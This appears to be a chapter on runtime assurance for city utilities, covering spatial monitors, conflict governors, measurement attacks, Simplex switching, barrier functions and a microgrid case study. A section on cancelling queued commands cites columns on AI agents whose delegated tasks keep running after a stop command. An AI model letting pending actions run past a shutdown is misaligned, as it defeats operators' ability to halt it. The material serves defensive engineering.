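An STL formula works well for a single gauge, but city rules mostly concern areas. Ma, Bartocci and colleagues collected 1,000 rules containing numbers from the standards, codes and laws of more than 70 cities. About 80 per cent named a kind of place, such as schools or parks, and 52 per cent concerned a total, average, count or extreme over an area. Two-thirds specified no time, which usually means the rule always applies. They list energy, environment, transport, emergencies and public safety as fields, but not water supply, and their two energy examples concern the temperature and airtightness of buildings. The study therefore describes municipal regulation and provides little information on the limits that engineers set inside pumping stations and substations.

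Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *SaSTL*, had already proposed an extension of STL for such rules, Spatial Aggregation Signal Temporal Logic. The 2021 paper added the margins. SaSTL has two new operators. Both start from a location and select others by distance and label, such as every gauge within 1 kilometre of a hospital. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the selection, $\mathcal{A}^{op}_{\mathcal{D}}\,x$ combines the readings of $x$ into a maximum, minimum, sum or average. $\mathcal{C}^{op}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\varphi$ first tests the condition $\varphi$ at each location, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and then combines the scores. Their average is the share of locations that pass. For example, the formula

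$$\mathcal{C}^{avg}_{([0,\infty),\,Street)}\big(\square_{[0,2]}(x_{PM} < Moderate)\big) > 0.9$$

requires particulate pollution to stay below "moderate" for two hours on more than 90 per cent of streets.

The choice of operator can hide a danger. Suppose four gauges around a hospital read 34, 33, 35 and 14 metres. The average is 29, so a rule that the average must exceed 25 holds with 4 metres to spare. A rule that three-quarters of the gauges must exceed 25 holds by 8 metres, the margin of the third-best gauge. (The 2021 paper's formal definition ranks margins from the smallest upwards, but a worked example there ranks them from the largest, which is the version that makes sense.) A rule that the minimum must exceed 25 fails by 11 metres, and the hospital's own connection may be at the fourth gauge. The school example from Ma and colleagues guards against this by limiting both the average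 noise nearby and the loudest reading.

SaSTL also counts a location with no reading as satisfying the rule. That is reasonable for a noise survey, where one broken microphone shouldn't make a whole city fail the rule. It is the wrong default for runtime assurance, because the monitor then raises no alarm at a location whose gauge has failed. A safety monitor should return "unknown" for that location and let the designer decide how the governor responds.

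Ma and colleagues report that SaSTL can express 950 of the 1,000 rules in a single formula each, compared with 184 for STL and 431 for two earlier spatial extensions. Graduate students judged which rules each language could express. The comparison somewhat understates what STL can do, since a utility could write a separate formula for each gauge. The 95 per cent figure for SaSTL measures how many rules it can express, not how accurately the monitor detects violations. The monitor calculates each formula exactly, so any errors would come from the sensors, but the experiments had no independent record of violations to check against.

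The experiments on real cities replayed old data. In Chicago, the monitor checked 80 rules every three hours against readings taken at 118 locations between January 2017 and May 2019. Two rules, on air quality near schools and lighting in high-crime blocks, were not met more than a fifth of the time. In Aarhus, Denmark, the monitor checked five rules on traffic around public events against 60 days of data from 449 observation points. Compliance was worst between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m., when it fell below half.

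Checking the 80 Chicago rules took about two hours in a straightforward implementation. Ma and colleagues cut this to 30 minutes by having the monitor evaluate the quickest parts of a formula first and divide the remaining locations among eight processor threads. For example, the monitor discards every location that is not near a school before averaging any air readings. Because each batch contains three hours of data, the last verdict still arrives three and a half hours after the batch begins, which is fast enough for managing air quality but too slow for controlling a pump or an inverter. In a simulated New York with about 10,000 sensor nodes, the same changes cut the time for five rules from 2,679 seconds to 101.

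### Conflicts between city services

The same researchers have used monitors to decide which commands reach a city's equipment. *Runtime Monitoring of Safety and Performance Requirements in Smart Cities* (Ma, Stankovic and Feng, 2017) proposes checking city services against formal rules while they run. CityGuard, a governor placed between the services and the equipment, checks for conflicts. Some are obvious, such as when one service requests a green light and another requests a red light at the same signal. Others arise only from combined effects. In one example, a traffic service diverts cars past homes near a chemical factory, and although the cars and the factory each keep their carbon monoxide within the limit, the total exceeds it.

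CityGuard first simulates each requested action separately and rejects any that would break a rule. It then looks for actions that target the same device, and finally simulates the remaining actions together. If two actions conflict, it accepts the one from the service with the higher priority. The suggested priority order is safety, emergencies, environment, then traffic.

Ma and colleagues tested CityGuard on a simulation of the lower half of Manhattan, with 102 streets and 454 traffic lights. They counted a collision whenever a vehicle came closer than its minimum distance to the one in front. When ten services ran one at a time, five of them caused a total of 20 collisions. With CityGuard there were none. A service that closes streets around accidents raised the average wait of emergency vehicles at a junction from 9.5 to 19.3 seconds, and CityGuard brought it back to 9.6. Ma and colleagues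 call this a 101 per cent improvement, though the wait fell by half. They also state that CityGuard does not guarantee safety.

Fixed priorities reject more requests than necessary, since a low-priority service loses all its requests even if only one causes trouble. CityResolver chooses among individual actions instead. It gives each action $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a variable $\mu_i$, equal to 1 if it accepts the action and 0 if not, and maximises $\sum w_i\mu_i$. Constraints prevent it from accepting contradictory actions or splitting up actions that depend on each other. In one example, a traffic service wants seven green signals along First Avenue while an emergency service wants three along East 4th Street, and the two routes cross at one junction. Emergency actions have a weight of 2 and traffic actions a weight of 1. Rejecting the traffic service's request at the shared junction scores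 12, while keeping the whole avenue green scores 9. The emergency service therefore gets its route, and the traffic service keeps its other six signals. CityResolver then simulates the best few options and either shows an operator which rules each would break or chooses by a rule the operator set in advance.

The table gives the number of broken rules in five simulated conflicts.

| Services in conflict | No control | CityGuard | CityResolver |
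|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Traffic, parking, events | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Air pollution, particulates, noise, events | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency, accident, repairs, pedestrians, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

In the first conflict, CityResolver made emergency vehicles wait longer than CityGuard did in order to reduce noise and pollution. The average wait was 9.8 seconds, just within the ten-second limit, compared with 6.7 seconds under CityGuard and 21 with no control.

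Ma and colleagues later put the SaSTL monitor in the same role for 30 simulated days in New York. The average wait fell from 112 to 59 seconds for vehicles and from 20.3 to 11.9 seconds for emergency vehicles. Average street noise fell from 73 to 41 decibels. That is more than a thousandfold drop in sound power, which is hard to believe for streets that still carry traffic. The results are more credible as evidence that conditions improved than as a measure of how much.

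All of these systems depend on forecasts. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) describes a monitor that accounts for forecast error. A neural network produces many forecasts, which form a band meant to contain the true value with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The rule is strongly satisfied if the whole band stays within the limit, and weakly satisfied if only part of it does. In a simulated city, this monitor recorded 189 violations, compared with 267 for an ordinary STL monitor, and emergency vehicles waited 10.7 seconds instead of 14.9.

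CityGuard and CityResolver had an easier task than they would in a real city, because the same traffic simulator predicted the effects of each action and stood in for the city. Both also assume a central operations centre that receives every service's data and may overrule every service's commands. In *DeResolver*, by Yuan, Ma and colleagues, services negotiate with one another instead, partly because they have private objectives. A water utility and a grid operator may be just as unwilling to share their measurements.

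### Sharing verdicts instead of data

Decentralised runtime verification gives each site its own monitor, which evaluates part of a formula on local readings and sends the other monitors a partial verdict. Suppose two utilities agree that whenever pump A stops, pump B must start within five minutes. If pump A stops at 14:00, its monitor sends pump B's monitor the remaining condition, "pump B starts by 14:05". Pump B's monitor can check this using only its own readings. Until pump B starts or the deadline passes, the verdict is "unknown", which these methods treat as a third value beside true and false.

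The data that sites must exchange depends on the rule being checked. For a rule about the lowest pressure in a district, each site sends its smallest margin, and the smallest of these is the district's margin. For a rule about an average, each site sends a sum and a count. Neither method reveals a utility's full records. A rule about the stability of a street of inverters is harder to split between sites, because stability depends on the slopes of all the control curves together.

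An "unknown" result is sometimes permanent. Suppose two conflicting traffic signals must never be green together. One signal's green ends at 10.00 seconds by its own clock, and the other's starts at 10.03 seconds by a second clock. The recorded gap is 0.03 seconds, but the clocks may differ by up to 0.05 seconds, so the true gap is between −0.02 and 0.08 seconds. The signals may have been green together for up to 0.02 seconds or not at all, and no later reading from the same clocks can settle which happened.

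Let $g$ be the recorded gap, $r$ the minimum gap the rule requires and $\varepsilon$ the largest possible difference between the clocks. The rule certainly held if $g \geq r + \varepsilon$ and certainly failed if $g < r - \varepsilon$. For values of $g$ in between, it is unknown whether the rule held.

Better clocks narrow this range. Requiring a longer safety gap can also help. Many junctions hold every approach at red for about a second between conflicting greens. If the rule requires a one-second gap, the same record is a clear violation, because the true gap was at most 0.08 seconds. If the second signal turns green only after receiving confirmation that the first is red, the order is certain whatever the clocks show. The conflict monitor in a junction's control cabinet reads all the lamps against one clock, so clock uncertainty matters mainly for rules that span several cabinets, such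 as those at a railway crossing and the road junction beside it.

Clock error matters more when the measured quantity changes quickly. In 0.05 seconds, the water level in a tank falling by 0.2 metres an hour drops less than 0.003 millimetres. In the same time, a 50-hertz alternating current goes through two and a half cycles, so comparing its waveform at two substations would be meaningless with a clock error of that size.

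### The cost of more sites

The time a central SaSTL monitor takes to check a rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of locations the rule covers. Ma and colleagues give the bound $O\big(|\phi|\,T(\log n + L/P)\big)$, where $|\phi|$ is the number of operators in the formula, $T$ the number of readings in its longest time interval, $n$ the number of locations in the city, $L$ the largest number of locations that any operator covers and $P$ the number of processor threads. Monitoring just New York's limit on how long vehicles may idle beside a school would require 40,000 streams of data, since the city has about 2,000 schools with 20 street segments around each.

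Decentralised monitors reduce the data that each site sends, but the number of messages can grow faster than the number of sites. Clock uncertainty increases a monitor's work much more steeply. If every site has one event whose order relative to the others is unknown, a monitor may have to consider all $2^n$ combinations of events that have and have not yet happened, where $n$ is the number of sites.

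| Sites | Messages per round, all to one centre | Messages per round, every site to every other | Combinations to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | about 10³⁰ |

The last column is a worst case. It doesn't apply to rules that every site can check separately, such as a minimum pressure, or to rules about pairs of neighbouring signals, where the monitor needs to compare only two clocks. Sites can also send fewer messages by passing combined verdicts along a chain or a tree, but each extra step delays the answer, so the governor has to switch earlier to stay safe. Designers benefit from writing network rules as collections of local ones wherever the physics allows it.

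### When some measurements are false

A false reading may be off by any amount, whereas clock error has a known bound. If two gauges on a tank read 2.0 and 0.8 metres, a monitor cannot tell which is wrong. With a third gauge, it can use the two that agree. To tolerate $q$ false gauges, the tank needs $2q + 1$ gauges in total.

Sensors at different places in a network usually measure different quantities, but these are physically related, so a monitor can often work out a missing one from the others. Water plants use such physical invariants, for instance the balance between a tank's inflow, outflow and level, to catch false readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines how much of this redundancy a Simplex-style design needs. It is a single-author preprint about mobile-phone networks, in which a learned controller shifts load between radio cells and some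 measurements come from customers' handsets.

The model is linear. The state $x$ lists the load on each cell, and it changes according to $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, where $u_k$ is the control action and $w_k$ a bounded disturbance. The sensors report $Cx_k$, apart from errors. The safety limit applies to $Hx$, which may be the whole state or only the quantities that matter for safety. Delete any set $\Gamma$ of $2q$ measurement channels, and let $\mathcal{N}(A, C_{\Gamma^c})$ be the set of changes in the state that the remaining channels could never detect, however long they recorded. The condition is

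$$\mathcal{N}(A, C_{\Gamma^c}) \subseteq \ker H \quad \text{for every } \Gamma \text{ with } |\Gamma| = 2q.$$

In words, if any $2q$ channels are ignored, the rest must still determine every quantity in the safety limit, though they need not determine anything else. The number is $2q$ for the same reason as with the gauges on the tank. The same readings can have two explanations, each with a different set of $q$ channels being wrong, so only the channels outside both sets can show which explanation is right.

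Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise or switching delay, a monitor can keep the system safe without interrupting the learned controller unnecessarily if and only if this condition holds. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the controller can drive the system into the undetectable states. With only one or two actuators in the test network, the controller could not do this, so the danger did not arise in that form.

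Most of the numbers come from a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels. The monitor could tolerate one false channel when the limit applied to every cell, two when it applied to a single cell, and three when it applied only to the total load. The hospital's pressure gauges involve the same trade-off. A total is easier to establish from doubtful readings, but it can look normal while one cell or tank is in trouble.

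Trusted sensors made a bigger difference. Some channels in the model are counters inside the base station, which handsets cannot falsify. With two such counters, the monitor could tolerate one false handset channel. Three counters determined the whole state by themselves, so all six handset channels could be false at once. Two adjacent counters did better than two on opposite sides of the ring, but Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result and recommends calculating the placement for each one. A faster version of the test took about three minutes for a network of 500 cells.

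Real sensors are noisy, and the recommended defence is a monitor that keeps every state consistent with the readings and acts on the worst of them. Provided that the model is right, the noise is within its bound and no more than $q$ channels are false, the true state is always among the candidates, so the monitor cannot overlook a danger. The cost is unnecessary switching. To avoid it, the network must satisfy

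$$\gamma \geq \frac{2\bar{v}}{\tau - \tau_0},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the safety quantities, $\bar{v}$ is the noise bound, $\tau$ is the level at which the monitor switches and $\tau_0$ is the level up to which the learned controller should be free to run. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.913, $\tau$ is 0.30 and $\tau_0$ is 0.20. With noise of 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.6 and the learned controller can run. With noise of 0.1 it is 2.0, and the monitor may hand control to the fallback while nothing is wrong. Under this defence, poor measurements cost availability before they cost safety. For a water utility that may mean a higher electricity bill, but where the fallback itself disrupts service, the cost could be serious.

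These calculations need an accurate model. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to 400 samples, an error of about 0.14 per cent was enough for the basic test to give three tolerable false channels instead of one. The value of $\gamma$ hardly changed, so an engineer should ask for $\gamma$ and the noise level as well as the number of tolerable false channels.

Al-Eryani tested a scheme that scores software agents by how well their messages agree with one another. It caught an agent that was simply wrong, cutting its trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the agents reasoned correctly from false measurements, their messages agreed, no score fell below 0.48, and the load went far past its limit. Monitors that exchange verdicts across a city's pumping stations could agree just as readily on verdicts based on false measurements, so at least some of them need measurements that do not come through the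 same doubtful channels.

The algebra carries over to city networks better than the numbers do. A tank's level depends linearly on the flows in and out, and the usual approximation for voltage on a distribution line is also linear. Pressure in pipes is nonlinear, so the condition holds there only near a chosen operating point. In power networks, the trusted channels would naturally be the meters in a utility's own substations, and the untrusted ones the readings from customers' inverters. But ownership is a poor guide to trust when faults are accidental. If a utility installs ten gauges of the same make, one bad software update can give it ten false channels at once.

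## When to take control from the learned controller

If a governor waits too long, the fallback can no longer prevent a failure. If it acts much earlier than necessary, the utility loses the savings it wanted from the learned controller, and operators may stop tolerating it. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system faced the same problem. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that one pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out what pilots would accept, engineers had them dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

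### A switching limit for a water tank

For a simple tank, an engineer can calculate by hand when the fallback controller should take over. Suppose a tank has an area of 100 square metres, and the water must not rise above 5 metres. A learned controller runs a pump that delivers up to 0.20 cubic metres a second, while customers draw at least 0.05. A gauge accurate to 0.02 metres reports the level every 60 seconds. The fallback controller reduces the pump's flow steadily to zero over 120 seconds, because a sudden stop could send a pressure surge through the pipes.

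At worst, the tank gains 0.15 cubic metres a second, so the level rises by 0.0015 metres a second, or 0.09 metres before the next reading. It also keeps rising for a while after the pump begins to stop. The pump's flow takes 90 seconds to drop to the 0.05 that customers draw. Over that time the net inflow falls steadily from 0.15 to zero, which adds 6.75 cubic metres of water, or 0.0675 metres of level. Finally, the gauge may read 0.02 metres too low. The highest reading at which the pump can safely run for another minute is therefore

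$$5 - 0.02 - 0.09 - 0.0675 = 4.8225 \text{ metres}.$$

Above about 4.82 metres, the governor must stop the pump at once. For other tanks, let $A$ be the area, $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ the largest inflow and smallest outflow, $T$ the time between readings, $\tau$ the stopping time and $e$ the gauge error. The limit is then

$$\ell_{switch} = \ell_{max} - e - \frac{q_{in}-q_{out}}{A}\,T - \frac{(q_{in}-q_{out})^2\,\tau}{2A\,q_{in}}.$$

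The next state must be recoverable as well as safe. Suppose the governor checked only that the next predicted level was below 5 metres. With the water at 4.90 metres, the prediction is 4.99, so the governor would let the pump run. It would stop the pump a minute later, but the water would still peak at 5.06 metres. A longer forecast would prevent this overflow, but no fixed length of forecast is enough for every system. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can pass through any number of states that break no limit but from which failure is already certain.

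Lost data can require a far larger safety margin than gauge error. If the pump keeps running for a further ten minutes without readings, the level could rise another 0.90 metres, which lowers the limit to about 3.92 metres. The safety margin then takes up 108 of the tank's 500 cubic metres, compared with 18 before. Alternatively, the governor can stop the pump whenever a reading is late. That keeps the limit at 4.82 metres, but every break in communication interrupts pumping. It also requires a working link between the governor and the pump. If that link can fail too, the pump needs its own rule to stop when commands stop arriving.

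The calculation assumes that the monitor produces its result immediately. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, consider monitors that may take up to the full interval between readings to produce a result. They prove that such a monitor is reliable if it looks ahead by the stopping time plus two intervals. For the tank, the extra minute would lower the limit to 4.73 metres.

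The assumption about demand matters just as much. If someone closes a valve and the outflow drops to zero, the level can rise 0.12 metres before the next reading and another 0.12 metres while the pump stops. From a reading of 4.82 metres, the water could reach 5.08 metres even though the monitor, governor and pump worked as designed.

### Barrier functions

A limit of 4.82 metres is right for a pump at full flow but too strict for one running slowly, which needs less room to stop. A barrier function covers every combination of level and flow. It is a function of the state that stays non-negative as long as the system remains in a set it can be kept inside. If $\ell$ is the level and $q$ the pump's current flow, a barrier function for the tank is

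$$h = 5 - \ell - 3(q - 0.05)^2 \quad \text{when } q > 0.05,$$

and simply $5 - \ell$ at lower flows. The squared term is the rise that would follow if the pump began to stop now. It equals 0.0675 metres at full flow and 0.0075 metres at half flow. With the water at 4.95 metres, $h$ is 0.0425 at half flow, so the fallback can still prevent an overflow. At full flow $h$ is −0.0175 and, if demand stays at its minimum, the tank will overflow whatever the governor does, although the water is still 5 centimetres below the limit.

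In general, the state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x,u)$ that depends on the command $u$. The barrier condition is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$; it is often a constant times $h$. The condition therefore allows $h$ to fall quickly when the system is far from danger and only slowly when it is close. Once $h$ reaches zero, it cannot fall further, so if $h$ starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative.

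In a Simplex design, engineers prove that the fallback can keep the system safe by checking in advance that its commands satisfy this condition. They then derive the switching condition from $h$. The tank's fallback passes this check because the level rises exactly as fast as the squared term shrinks while the pump is stopping, which keeps $h$ constant until the water peaks. Governors can also apply the condition to each of the learned controller's commands, and several controllers can share a barrier.

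The condition assumes that the governor acts continuously. If the monitor takes one reading a minute, $h$ must be at least 0.11 metres to cover 0.09 metres of further rise and 0.02 metres of gauge error. At full flow, this again gives the limit of 4.82 metres.

Finding $h$ is easy for one tank but much harder for a network. Hobbs and colleagues note that computers can search for barrier functions automatically if polynomials describe the system, though the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation. The set found this way may be much smaller than the set of states from which the fallback can recover, in which case the governor intervenes too early.

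Engineers can also train a neural network to act as the barrier function, but they must then check the network. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for a simulated satellite approaching another. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a standard verification tool had not finished after two hours. Their monitor instead checks the barrier during operation, and only in the region the satellite could soon reach. This took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control steps. For a 16-layer network known to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second forecast and in 181 with a 20-second forecast. Henzinger and colleagues caution that a fail-safe may still react too late if the system is already near the edge of the certified region. A warning that the barrier is wrong also helps only if engineers have a reason other than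 the barrier to trust the fallback.

### Switching, filtering and shielding

Instead of switching to the fallback's command, a filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. It solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0,$$

where $u_{des}$ is the learned controller's command and $u$ must be within the equipment's capacity.

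Suppose the tank's pump could change its flow instantly. The barrier function would then be $h = 5 - \ell$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.001h$, the condition becomes $q \leq 0.05 + 0.1(5 - \ell)$. If the learned controller keeps requesting the full 0.20 cubic metres a second, the filter allows it up to 3.5 metres, then limits the flow to 0.15 at 4 metres, 0.10 at 4.5 metres and 0.05 at 5 metres. Requests below the limit pass unchanged. The pump slows gradually and the water never passes 5 metres. With $\alpha(h) = 0.01h$, the filter would not intervene until 4.85 metres, but it would then reduce the flow ten times as steeply as the level rose. Hobbs and colleagues describe this choice between a gradual response deep inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge.

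The simple filter doesn't work for the real pump, which takes two minutes to stop. A new command changes how fast the flow increases or decreases, but it has no immediate effect on how fast the level rises. The condition for $h = 5 - \ell$ therefore doesn't contain the command, so the filter can't enforce it by changing the command. Including the flow in the barrier function, as in the earlier formula, solves this problem. The designer must also show that, in every state the filter allows, at least one command within the pump's capacity satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the system could reach a state in which the filter has no safe command to send.

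Neither calculation suits equipment with only a few possible actions. A valve may be only open or closed. The runtime assurance design RADICS was tried on traffic signals, which have no safe setting halfway between two greens. For such equipment, designers can use a shield, which lists the safe actions in each state and lets the learned controller choose among them. An action is safe if some sequence of later actions can still avoid failure. For two on–off pumps filling a tank, the list would depend on both the water level and which pumps were running, because a pump still delivers water as it slows down.

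| Method | What reaches the equipment | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | The learned controller's command or the fallback's | Any equipment with a trusted fallback | Abrupt changes and wear |
| Filtering | The permitted command closest to the learned controller's | Pumps, inverters and other adjustable equipment | Needs a barrier function and a good model |
| Shielding | The learned controller's choice from a list of safe actions | Signals, breakers and on–off pumps | Computing the list can be expensive |

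Miller and colleagues point out that computing a shield requires a model of the plant, because it means solving a game against the environment. They also show that switching at the edge of the recoverable states can block safe behavior. In their example, the learned controller enters a state from which the fallback would fail, but always returns safely without help. A switching rule based on the fallback would prevent it from entering that state.

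To recover such opportunities, they also train the switching rule with reinforcement learning, using a penalty so large that no unsafe run can have a positive score. In simulations of cars and aircraft, their rule kept every run safe and often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than forecast-based rules did. However, their proof applies to the best possible switching rule, which training only approximates, and they chose among the trained networks by testing which ones were safe. This approach also makes the switching rule a learned component. For a tank or a pump, it seems reasonable to give up a little performance for a rule that an engineer can check by hand.

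### When to hand control back

Once the fallback has made the system safe, the governor needs a return condition, which sets when the learned controller may resume. The simplest is to return control as soon as the switching condition is no longer met, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design. This would work badly in the invented tank. Suppose that customers draw only the minimum, the learned controller always requests full flow, and the pump restarts as soon as control returns. The pump stops when the level passes 4.82 metres and restarts a few minutes later, when the level drops just below that mark. The cycle repeats every eight minutes, so the motor starts more than seven times an hour, although the water stays below 5 metres throughout.

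If the governor instead waits until the level falls to 4 metres, the pump restarts about every 44 minutes. The gap between the two levels is a dead band, in which the governor does not switch controllers.

WaterTech Online's *New instrumentation eliminates rapid water pump cycling* describes a case at a small municipal utility that used ordinary automation and no learned controller. A level switch stopped a pump when the water in a measuring well beside the pump's inlet fell too low. Stopping the pump slowed the water in the inlet pipe, which raised the pressure there and lifted the level in the well. The dead band was probably only a few inches wide, so this small rise restarted the pump. The pump went on and off rapidly until its motor protection shut it down. By the time a technician arrived, another pump had refilled the tank and nothing looked wrong. The utility is installing new level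 instruments and adding a dead band to the control system. Engineers choosing a dead band need to allow for how switching the pump changes the reading.

Designers can also set a minimum holding time, or keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, which Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Some other systems require a person to reset them, which makes sense when the cause of the switch is unknown.

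Leaving the fallback in control for too long is also risky. The tank's fallback prevents an overflow by stopping the pump. With the pump off, even minimum demand would lower the water from 4.9 metres to the fire reserve of 1 metre in a little over two hours. The fallback therefore needs a rule for restarting the pump as well as one for stopping it.

### Cancelling commands that are already queued

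Taking control from the learned controller doesn't undo the commands it has already sent. Suppose the tank's learned controller sends the pump's local controller a schedule that includes a start at 14:30. At 14:10 the level passes the limit, and the governor sends a single command to stop the pump. If the schedule remains in the local controller's memory, the pump starts again at 14:30. By then, at minimum demand, the level has fallen to about 4.35 metres. At full flow the tank would overflow about seven minutes later, unless the governor detected the restart and sent another stop command.

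Recent writing about AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, raises the same problem. Tsipursky argues in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that stopping an agent achieves little if its queued changes and delegated tasks can still run. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column by the same writer in Water Online, applies the argument to water utilities. *AI's kill switch*, in Gulf News, reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. These opinion columns are mostly about office and network software and report no tests on pumps or power equipment, but their reasoning still applies to any controller that plans ahead.

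One remedy is to number each period of control. When the governor takes over, it increases the number, and the pump's local controller then rejects any command with a lower number, including commands delayed in the network. Each command can also carry an expiry time. Tsipursky recommends a similar time limit for an agent's credentials and says delegated tasks should inherit it.

Clearing the queue can leave a sequence half finished. If the learned controller is switching from one pump to another, it may have started the second pump and queued a command to stop the first. Cancelling that command leaves both pumps running. The fallback should command every device it is responsible for, instead of assuming they are in their usual states.

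Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an operator withdraws permission halfway through a set of harmless simulated changes, then checks independently that the changes still queued did not go ahead. At a pumping station, the operator could check a flow meter, because a status light on the screen may only confirm that someone sent the stop command.

### BC-Simplex on a simulated microgrid

A governor has only milliseconds to act on an inverter, compared with minutes for a tank. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) designed a switching test fast enough for an inverter, called BC-Simplex. A microgrid is a small electricity network with its own sources that can run connected to the main grid or alone. They simulated one with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator in RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator that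 the power industry uses.

The learned controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to regulate the solar inverter's voltage. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard type that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts.

Earlier designs that combined Simplex with barrier functions computed every state the system could reach in the next step, which is slow. BC-Simplex uses a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's future value from its present value and its rates of change. If the learned controller's command is $u$ and a control step lasts $\eta$, the predicted value of the barrier function at the end of the step is

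$$\hat{h}(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i,$$

where $h^{(i)}$ is the $i$th time derivative of $h$. Damare and colleagues also compute $\lambda(u)$, the largest error this prediction could have while the state remains within its operating bounds. The decision module switches to the fallback if $\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \leq 0$, or if the state is so close to those bounds that it might cross them within the step. The difficult calculations happen in advance, so the module only has to evaluate polynomials. Their proof treats the prediction for the end of the step as a lower limit for the whole step. This need not be true if $h$ dips and recovers in between, though there is little time for that in a step of 3.2 milliseconds.

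In one experiment, a controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the neural network, to show how early the governor would intervene. On average over 100 runs with the microgrid connected to the main grid, the governor switched after 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The margin was about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, and the voltage at switching was 0.46 per cent below the limit. This is close to the last moment at which switching would work.

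The neural network brought the voltage to within 0.001 kilovolts of its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. With the diesel generator connected and the microgrid running alone, the times were 76.8 and 108.8 milliseconds. The governor never had to intervene in these runs, so they show the benefit of the learned controller but provide little evidence about the protection.

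Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the neural network's inputs that would make it send an unsafe command. They found eight such changes in the simplest configuration and fewer in the other two. All of them led to a voltage violation when the neural network ran alone, but none did with BC-Simplex.

Control returned to the neural network once the state was well inside its operating bounds and $h(x) \geq m\eta|\dot{h}(x)|$, meaning that the margin would last at least $m$ more steps at its current rate of change. The fallback held control for an average of 7 or 8 steps with $m = 2$ and 16 to 19 with $m = 4$, and the researchers retrained the network during that time. With $m = 4$, the retrained network no longer failed on any of the inputs they had found to cause failures, but with $m = 2$ it still failed on some. The researchers consider the return condition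 irrelevant to safety. However, their switching logic, as written, does not test the neural network's first command after a return, and an engineer copying the design would do well to add that check.

The neural network ran on a computer off campus. Sending it a measurement and receiving its command took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control step, so every command arrived one step late. The decision module was inside the simulator and could still test each command against the current state. If the module had also been off campus, the delay would have used up much of its three-step margin.

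The guarantee also depends on the model behind the barrier function. The model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08 per cent in the grid-connected case and 0.21 per cent with all three sources running. Real equipment would probably differ more, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty for future work.

BC-Simplex governed only one solar inverter. The battery and the diesel generator kept their ordinary controllers, so the experiment did not test what happens when several learned controllers respond to one another or several governors switch at once. If the neighbouring sources also had learned controllers, the model used to derive the barrier function might no longer describe the network the inverter was connected to.

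## How local limits can protect the whole network

Two charging sites for electric buses share a transformer that can carry 10 MW. The simplest protection gives each site a fixed limit of 5 MW. The total then never exceeds 10 MW, whatever either site does, and the sites don't need to communicate. But the limits stop the first site from drawing 8 MW while the second draws 1 MW, even though a total of 9 MW is safe.

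On a graph of one site's load against the other's, the safe combinations fill a triangle, and the two limits allow only a square with half its area. No safe pair of fixed limits allows the whole triangle. Limits of 8 and 2 MW, for example, would let the first site draw its 8 MW but would prevent both from drawing 5 MW. With $n$ sites and equal limits, the share of safe combinations still allowed is $n!/n^n$, or 22 per cent for three sites, 4 per cent for five and 0.04 per cent for ten. Sites with similar demand lose much less than these figures suggest.

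If the sites can measure the total load, they can do better. Suppose that once a minute each site may raise its load by up to half the spare capacity. If both start at 1 MW and only the first needs more, its load rises to 5, then 7, then 8 MW. If both need more, each takes at most half the spare capacity, so the total stays within 10 MW.

This rule works only if the sites use fresh readings. Suppose the second site also starts raising its load in the second minute, but its reading is a minute old. The first site goes from 5 to 7 MW as before. The second site's reading still shows a total of 2 MW, so it adds 4 MW and the total reaches 12 MW. The rule also forbids some safe exchanges. At full load, the second site could drop 3 MW while the first adds 3 MW, but the rule doesn't let the first site add load when there is no spare capacity. To make that exchange in a single step, the sites would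 have to agree on it beforehand.

### The Distributed Simplex Architecture

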